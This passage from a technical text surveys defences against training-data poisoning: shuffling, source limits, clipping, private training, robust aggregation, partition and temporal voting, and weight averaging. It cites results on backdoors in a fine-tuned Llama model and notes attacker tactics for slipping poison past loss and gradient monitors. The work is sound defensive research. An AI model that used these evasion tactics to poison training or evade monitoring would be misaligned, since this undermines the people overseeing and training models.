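The calculation at the start of this section depends on how much poisoning raises each sample's loss. If the increase is only a tenth of a standard deviation, the mean loss of a fully poisoned batch of 100 is 1 standard error above normal, the same shift that ten poisoned samples would cause if each one's loss rose by a full standard deviation. An attacker who controls the data loader can also mix high-loss samples with easy ones to keep the mean normal. A monitor that records the spread of losses within each batch might catch this.

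Koh and colleagues designed poisoned points to have low loss. They first chose parameters that fit the training data well but did badly on test data, then designed points that a model with those parameters would also fit well. A filter that trains on all the data and discards points with high loss would therefore keep them. However, these points have low loss on the poisoned model, and a full batch of them might still have high loss on a clean model. A monitor that checks each batch before the update could then detect it.

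Gradient length can be just as uninformative. The flipped labels, for example, produced gradients whose lengths stayed within about 3% of those of honest ones. A harmful batch must change the gradient, but the change can be too small to notice in a single summary figure. Suppose a batch has a normal gradient of length 1, and the poison adds a harmful part of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The total length is √(1 + 0.09), or about 1.04, and the cosine similarity with the normal gradient is about 0.96. In *OPEN-1B*, one update in 20 had a gradient at least 1.8 times as long as the median, so a 4% increase would not stand out. Counting sources could still reveal this batch if its samples came from one contributor, because the count does not depend on what the samples contain.

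## Limiting what any one batch can do

Shuffling is the least demanding defence against concentrated poisoning. In the running example, a shuffle spreads 100 poisoned samples randomly across 100 batches, and the batch with the most poisoned samples usually gets about four. The chance that any batch in the epoch gets ten or more is about 5 in a million. Over ten epochs, with a reshuffle before each, that chance rises to about 5 in 100,000.

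Shuffling the training data leaves the number of poisoned samples unchanged. It reduces the worst damage to general accuracy but may make a backdoor more effective. It also doesn't protect against someone who controls the data loader, because that person also controls the shuffling.

### Streams and limits on each source

A program can shuffle a live stream only within a buffer, because it can't mix a sample with others that have not arrived yet. The program might hold 1,000 samples, draw one at random for training and replace it with the next arrival. A burst of 100 poisoned samples then makes up about a tenth of the buffer and leaves it gradually, with about nine in the densest batch. In the one-parameter example, this lowers the largest shift from 1.0 to about 0.39, and a buffer of 10,000 samples lowers it to 0.08.

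Buffering delays when the model learns from new samples. On average, a sample waits ten batches in the smaller buffer and 100 in the larger one, so a model that forecasts prices could fall out of date. A service that uses test-time adaptation can still answer each user immediately and delay only the update.

A defender can also limit how many samples from one source may enter a batch, but the limit has to be strict. If it is ten, an attacker with one source can still fill a tenth of each of ten consecutive batches and shift the parameter by 0.68. A limit of five reduces the shift to 0.45, and a limit of two to 0.20. Limiting the source over a longer stretch as well works better. If at most ten of its samples may appear in any ten consecutive batches, the attacker has to space the poison out, and the largest shift is about 0.15.

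Limiting the total number of samples from each source reduces how many poisoned samples an attacker can contribute, so it helps whether the poison is concentrated in one batch or spread out. It also discards data from large honest sources. All of these limits depend on knowing who the sources are, and Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker can pose as many users. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, which a hospital network could do but a company that scrapes the web could not.

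### Clipping the batch or each sample

Gradient clipping limits how far one update can move the model. In the one-parameter example, a limit of 1 cuts the shift caused by a fully poisoned batch from 1.0 to 0.1, the same shift that dispersed poison causes.

The same limit does nothing against ten consecutive batches with ten poisoned samples each. Their average gradients are never longer than 1, so the program never clips them. To reduce the poisoned samples' effect, the program can clip each sample's gradient before averaging.

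| Arrangement of 100 poisoned samples | Largest shift, no clipping | Batch gradient clipped to 1 | Each sample's gradient clipped to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ten consecutive batches, 10 in each | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Every batch, 1 in each | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Clipping each sample's gradient weakens all three arrangements by about the same factor, because every poisoned gradient in the example is ten times the limit. It takes more computation and memory than normal training, which needs only the batch's average gradient. It also shrinks the gradients of rare but clean samples, which the model may not have learned yet.

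A low limit also slows ordinary learning. If the model in the example started at 10, then without clipping it would need 22 clean updates to reach 1, and with a limit of 1 it would need 90. With Adam, clipping also prevents one poisoned batch from inflating the running average of squared gradients, which would slow the repair that follows.

### Clipping with added noise

Differentially private training clips each sample's gradient and adds random noise to the result. It is meant to hide whether any one record was in the training data, but it also limits what a poisoned record can do. Hong and colleagues tested it in 2020 on small models, often with too little noise to give meaningful privacy. It roughly halved the accuracy lost to random label flips and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned sample. When the targeted attack could use several samples, it needed more of them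 to succeed than it did without the method. The method did little against one strong attack on general accuracy, though the researchers considered that attack unrealistic.

The protection also depended on the number of poisoned samples in newer work on language models. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested a backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. Private training suppressed the backdoor with 67 poisoned records and partly suppressed it with 673, but did not contain it with 3,367. This pattern makes sense because the privacy guarantee concerns the influence of a single record and weakens as the attacker adds more. Private training also lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 7.6 percentage points.

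*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) studies another kind of harm, in which poisoned samples make a language model memorise private records that the attacker has never seen. Private training stopped the model from generating those records directly. A different extraction method still recovered them unless the training added so much noise that the model became much less useful.

None of these experiments compared concentrated with dispersed poison. The calculation above suggests that clipping each sample should help against both, but the Llama results show that a large enough budget can overcome it.

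### Medians and trimmed means inside a batch

A program can also replace the average gradient with a statistic that extreme values affect less. One option is the coordinate-wise median, which is the middle value of the samples' gradients for each parameter. Another is the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In federated learning, the program applies these statistics to the clients' updates instead of the samples' gradients.

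Suppose a batch in the one-parameter example has 90 clean samples with gradients near 0 and ten poisoned ones with gradients of −10. The median is near 0, so the poison has almost no effect. A trimmed mean that discards 10% at each end also removes all ten poisoned values. But if 51 of the 100 samples are poisoned, the median is −10, and the batch moves the parameter as far as if all 100 were poisoned. The median therefore blocks poison spread thinly across batches, but an attacker who concentrates it in one batch needs only about half as many samples as with an ordinary mean to get the full effect.

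Karimireddy and colleagues prove that when more than half of the values in a batch are malicious, any rule that uses only that batch can have unlimited error, because nothing in the batch shows which group is honest.

Even a small poisoned minority can do harm when honest gradients vary widely. The attacker can keep each poisoned gradient within the normal range and push in the same direction at every update, so small errors add up. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that their label flips, designed to attack plain averaging, also damaged networks trained with a median or a 10% trimmed mean. In these tests, the flips did nearly as much damage as a well-known attack in which malicious clients send invented gradients. The flipped labels belonged to real images, so their gradients were probably normal enough to escape removal.

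A median can also damage a model when there is no attack. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which each class was half as common as the one before. The two most common classes made up 75% of the data, and models trained with median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, because the rules discarded the gradients of the other eight digits as outliers.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) raises a similar problem for distributed training. It proves that plain averaging has the lowest possible order of error under label poisoning when the participants' data differ enough. More elaborate rules do not always do better, so a defender should test a median on the real data before relying on it.

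### Rules that remember earlier updates

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule that ignores earlier updates leaves an error that never disappears, however long training lasts. Their centred clipping rule starts from the previous combined gradient, v, and limits how far each new gradient can pull it:

new v = v + average of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ ÷ length of (xᵢ − v))

Each xᵢ is a gradient from one participant, and τ is the limit. No term in the average can be longer than τ, so v can't move by more than τ in one step, even if every gradient in the batch is poisoned. If v starts at 0 and τ is 1, a fully poisoned batch in the one-parameter example moves v to −1 instead of −10, and the parameter shifts by 0.1. A second fully poisoned batch could move v to −2, so the limit protects less well against a long run of poisoned batches.

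The formal guarantee holds only when at most 10% of the gradients are malicious. If δ is the malicious share and ρ² is the bound on the expected squared distance between two honest gradients, the expected squared error is at most 4,000 × δ × ρ². At a share of 10%, that is 400ρ², which is too loose to be much use in practice, though Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten the constant. They tested centred clipping with 25 participants, of whom 5 were malicious in most attacks and 11 in one. It did best in almost every case and also worked on the unbalanced digits.

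Their other remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging about ten updates cuts the random variation between honest participants to about a third. A small change that a malicious participant adds to every gradient stays the same size, so it stands out about three times as much.

This remedy works only if the malicious participants keep the same identities. If different participants could be malicious in each round, no rule could remove the error. An ordinary training program that draws new samples for each batch has no lasting participants, although it could group the samples by source.

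A defender can also take a median across batches. Suppose the program computes the average gradients of nine batches at the same parameters, then makes one update with their median instead of nine separate updates. A single fully poisoned batch has almost no effect on that median, and an attacker would need to control five of the nine batches to determine it. But if every batch contains one poisoned sample, all nine averages shift by the same amount, and so does the median. A median across batches removes concentrated poison but not dispersed poison, which is the reverse of what a median inside a batch does.

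### Voting among separately trained models

Voting among separately trained models can similarly limit the influence of poisoned samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into partitions, trains a classifier on each one and lets the classifiers vote on every input. A hash function assigns each sample to a partition by turning the sample's content into a number, so adding or removing a sample affects only one partition and changes at most one vote.

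Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a picture, with 61 for "cat" and 20 for "dog", the runner-up. If an attacker had added 20 samples to the training data, the vote could shift to 41 against 40 at worst, so the prediction would not change. Altering a sample amounts to removing one and adding another, which may affect two partitions, so the same lead protects against ten altered samples. Guaranteeing a prediction against the 100 altered samples in the running example would require a lead of about 400 votes, and therefore at least 400 classifiers, each trained on about 25 samples.

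Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10 and 20 on traffic signs. If the attacker can only flip labels, a variant that also learns from all the unlabelled images gives a guarantee against more than 600 flips on the digits and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained without poisoned data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method by assigning each sample to several classifiers following a set plan.

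Much larger guarantees may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean samples to learn, a dataset of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. For a task that takes 1,000 samples, a dataset of 10,000 could tolerate about ten poisoned samples, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

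The guarantee does not depend on when the poisoned samples arrive, because the hash spreads a burst over many partitions and the program sorts each partition before training. Concentrating the poisoned samples weakens the attack only when they share a partition. If the defender assigned whole deliveries to partitions instead, 100 poisoned samples in one delivery could change only one vote, while one poisoned sample in each of 100 deliveries could change up to 100 votes.

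The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from a small part of the data. The defender also has to run every classifier on every input, which would take a lot of computation for a large language model.

### Limiting how long an attack lasts

Wang and Feizi's temporal aggregation assigns data to models by date. The operator trains a new model each period, such as a month, and the most recent models vote. If each model uses only one month of data, an attack that lasts one month can change only one vote, whether it adds 100 samples or a million.

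Suppose 24 models, each trained on one month of data, vote on a headline, with 17 for "politics" and 5 for the runner-up. A five-month attack could change the result to 12 against 10 at worst, so the prediction is safe. A six-month attack could produce a tie. If each model used three months of data, one month's poison would enter three models, and the same lead would protect against attacks of at most three months. In general, an attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models, where n is the number of periods of data in each model.

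Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, in 41 categories. Using 24 models, each trained on one month of data, they guaranteed the predictions for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks lasting as long as 6 to 9 months. The guarantee also held against attacks that began as early as 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, even if they were still under way at that point. Accuracy was slightly lower than the 54.1% achieved by a single model trained on the latest month.

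An attacker can get around the limit on duration by spreading the poison over two years, a few samples each month. All 24 models then contain poison, although each sample still affects only one of them. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot forge dates, though they may still choose when to post something, or block someone's upload and resubmit it later.

Temporal aggregation needs little extra training if the operator already trains a new model every month. It must run all 24 models on each input, but this takes less computation if the models share most of their layers, as they did in the experiment. The shared layers must then come from a source that the attacker has not poisoned.

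Old data can also make predictions worse. For world news, a single model's accuracy fell from 59% with one month of training data to 26% with twelve. For travel headlines it rose from 52% to 62%, so the best amount of training data depends on how quickly the subject changes.

### Learning from untrusted sources

Statistical theory helps explain why poison can be less harmful when it all comes from a few sources. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) consider a program that estimates how often each of several outcomes occurs, such as how often people mean each possible word when they make a certain typing error. Many sources each contribute a group of samples, and a small share of them are malicious. Qiao and Valiant call each group a batch, but it need not match a batch used in training.

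Suppose a word is correct half the time and each source contributes 100 samples. Honest contributions typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points. If a malicious source reports 100%, the program can easily spot and discard its contribution. To avoid this, the source has to stay within the normal range, perhaps by reporting 55%. If 1% of sources do so, the overall estimate moves by only 0.05 percentage points.

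Now suppose the attacker changes one sample in every contribution. Each source's figure moves by 1 point, well within normal variation, so no source stands out. The overall estimate also moves by 1 point, 20 times as far as before, although the attacker altered the same number of samples.

Jain and Orlitsky (2019) show in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* that if an attacker can corrupt a share β of the samples anywhere, no method can guarantee an error below β. Error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all outcomes. If the attacker instead corrupts a share β of the batches, each containing n samples, Qiao and Valiant's lower limit on the error is β/√(2n). With β at 1% and n at 100, the two limits are 0.01 and 0.0007.

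Practical methods may not reach the lower limit. Qiao and Valiant give one that comes within a constant factor of it, but only if fewer than one source in 900 is malicious, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Jain and Orlitsky give a much faster method whose guarantee covers up to 40% malicious sources. It bounds the error by

100β √(ln(1/β) ÷ n)

In the same example, the bound is 0.21, which is too large to be useful. It drops below 0.01 only when each source contributes more than about 46,000 samples. The method did much better in simulations, where its estimates were nearly as accurate as estimates made with knowledge of which sources were malicious.

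The advantage also disappears when there is too little data or when honest sources differ too much. With 10,000 samples and two outcomes, chance alone produces an error of about 0.008, far more than 0.0007. If honest sources can differ from the true frequencies by 0.01 in total, no method can guarantee an error below 0.02. The theory concerns simple frequencies, and its guarantees do not carry over to neural networks.

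Shuffling breaks up a cluster of poisoned samples during training, but if the training program also discards the record of who supplied each sample, the defender loses the information that would make the cluster easy to remove. The program should therefore save each sample's source and arrival time before shuffling.

### Averaging the model's parameters

In weight averaging, the program deploys a second copy of the model, whose parameters are a running average of the training copy's parameters. If each new set of parameters has a weight of 1% in the average, the full batch in the one-parameter example still moves the training copy by 1.0, but it moves the averaged copy by at most about 0.08. The result is about the same for ten consecutive batches, whose effect batch clipping did not reduce. With a weight of 0.1%, the full batch moves the averaged copy by at most about 0.01.

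Averaging does not help against poisoning that shifts the parameters steadily in one direction. Under dispersed poisoning, the averaged parameter eventually settles at 0.101, the same value as the parameter being trained. For the same reason, a backdoor that survives clean training will eventually appear in the averaged copy.

The averaged copy is also slower to learn from clean data. With a weight of 1%, it takes about 70 updates to move halfway to a new set of parameters, and with 0.1% it takes about 700. Keeping the copy requires extra memory for the second set of parameters, but very little computation.

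### Defences for test-time adaptation

Su and colleagues tested weight averaging together with three other defences on the degraded photographs in CIFAR10-C. They started with a simple adaptation method that makes the model's predictions more confident:

- An entropy threshold excludes uncertain inputs from the update. With ten classes, the model has to be about 98% sure of its prediction.
- Data augmentation makes altered copies of each input and trains the model to give consistent predictions for them.
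- Weight averaging gives each new set of parameters a weight of 0.1%, and the averaged model guides the updates.
- Random restoration resets each parameter to its original value with a probability of 1%.

The attacker supplied half of all inputs at regular intervals. The table shows the share of benign inputs that the model misclassified.

| Defences | Error, low-entropy attack | Error, high-entropy attack |
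|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |

A model that never adapts, and so cannot be poisoned in this way, misclassified 43.8%. Adapting under attack without defences was therefore worse than not adapting, but adapting with three defences cut the error by more than half. The threshold helped much more against the high-entropy attack, which uses inputs designed to produce uncertain predictions, than against the low-entropy attack, whose inputs produce confident ones.

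Su and colleagues added most of the defences one after another, so the table does not show how well augmentation or averaging would work alone. Averaging may look less useful than it is because augmentation had already removed most of the damage.

They also did not repeat these tests with poison in bursts. Their main comparison included CoTTA, which uses averaging, augmentation and restoration. Under the high-entropy attack, CoTTA's error was 17.5% with regular poison and 20.9% with a burst, although its error without an attack was almost the same in both cases. This result covers one method and one attack, but it suggests that defenders should test these defences against bursts too.

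Each defence has a drawback. A strict threshold leaves fewer inputs to learn from, and may exclude the unusual ones that the model most needs to adapt to. Augmentation requires running the model several times on each input. Restoration undoes legitimate adaptation as well as poisoning. After 100 updates, it has reset about 63% of the parameters at least once.

### Ending with clean training

A defender with some trusted data can save it for the end of training. This helps most against a late burst, which would otherwise have no clean updates after it.

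As in the earlier calculation, the repair is much slower in directions where the loss has little curvature. Many training runs also reduce the learning rate almost to zero by the end, so clean updates at that stage would change very little. The defender may need to raise the rate again, which risks making the model forget other things it has learned.

Clean training is a less dependable defence against backdoors. In the experiments described earlier, some backdoors faded almost completely, but others survived thousands of clean examples. The defence also fails if the data aren't clean. If the last samples come from the same open source as the rest, the attacker can poison them too, and the final stage becomes the best place for a burst of poisoned samples.
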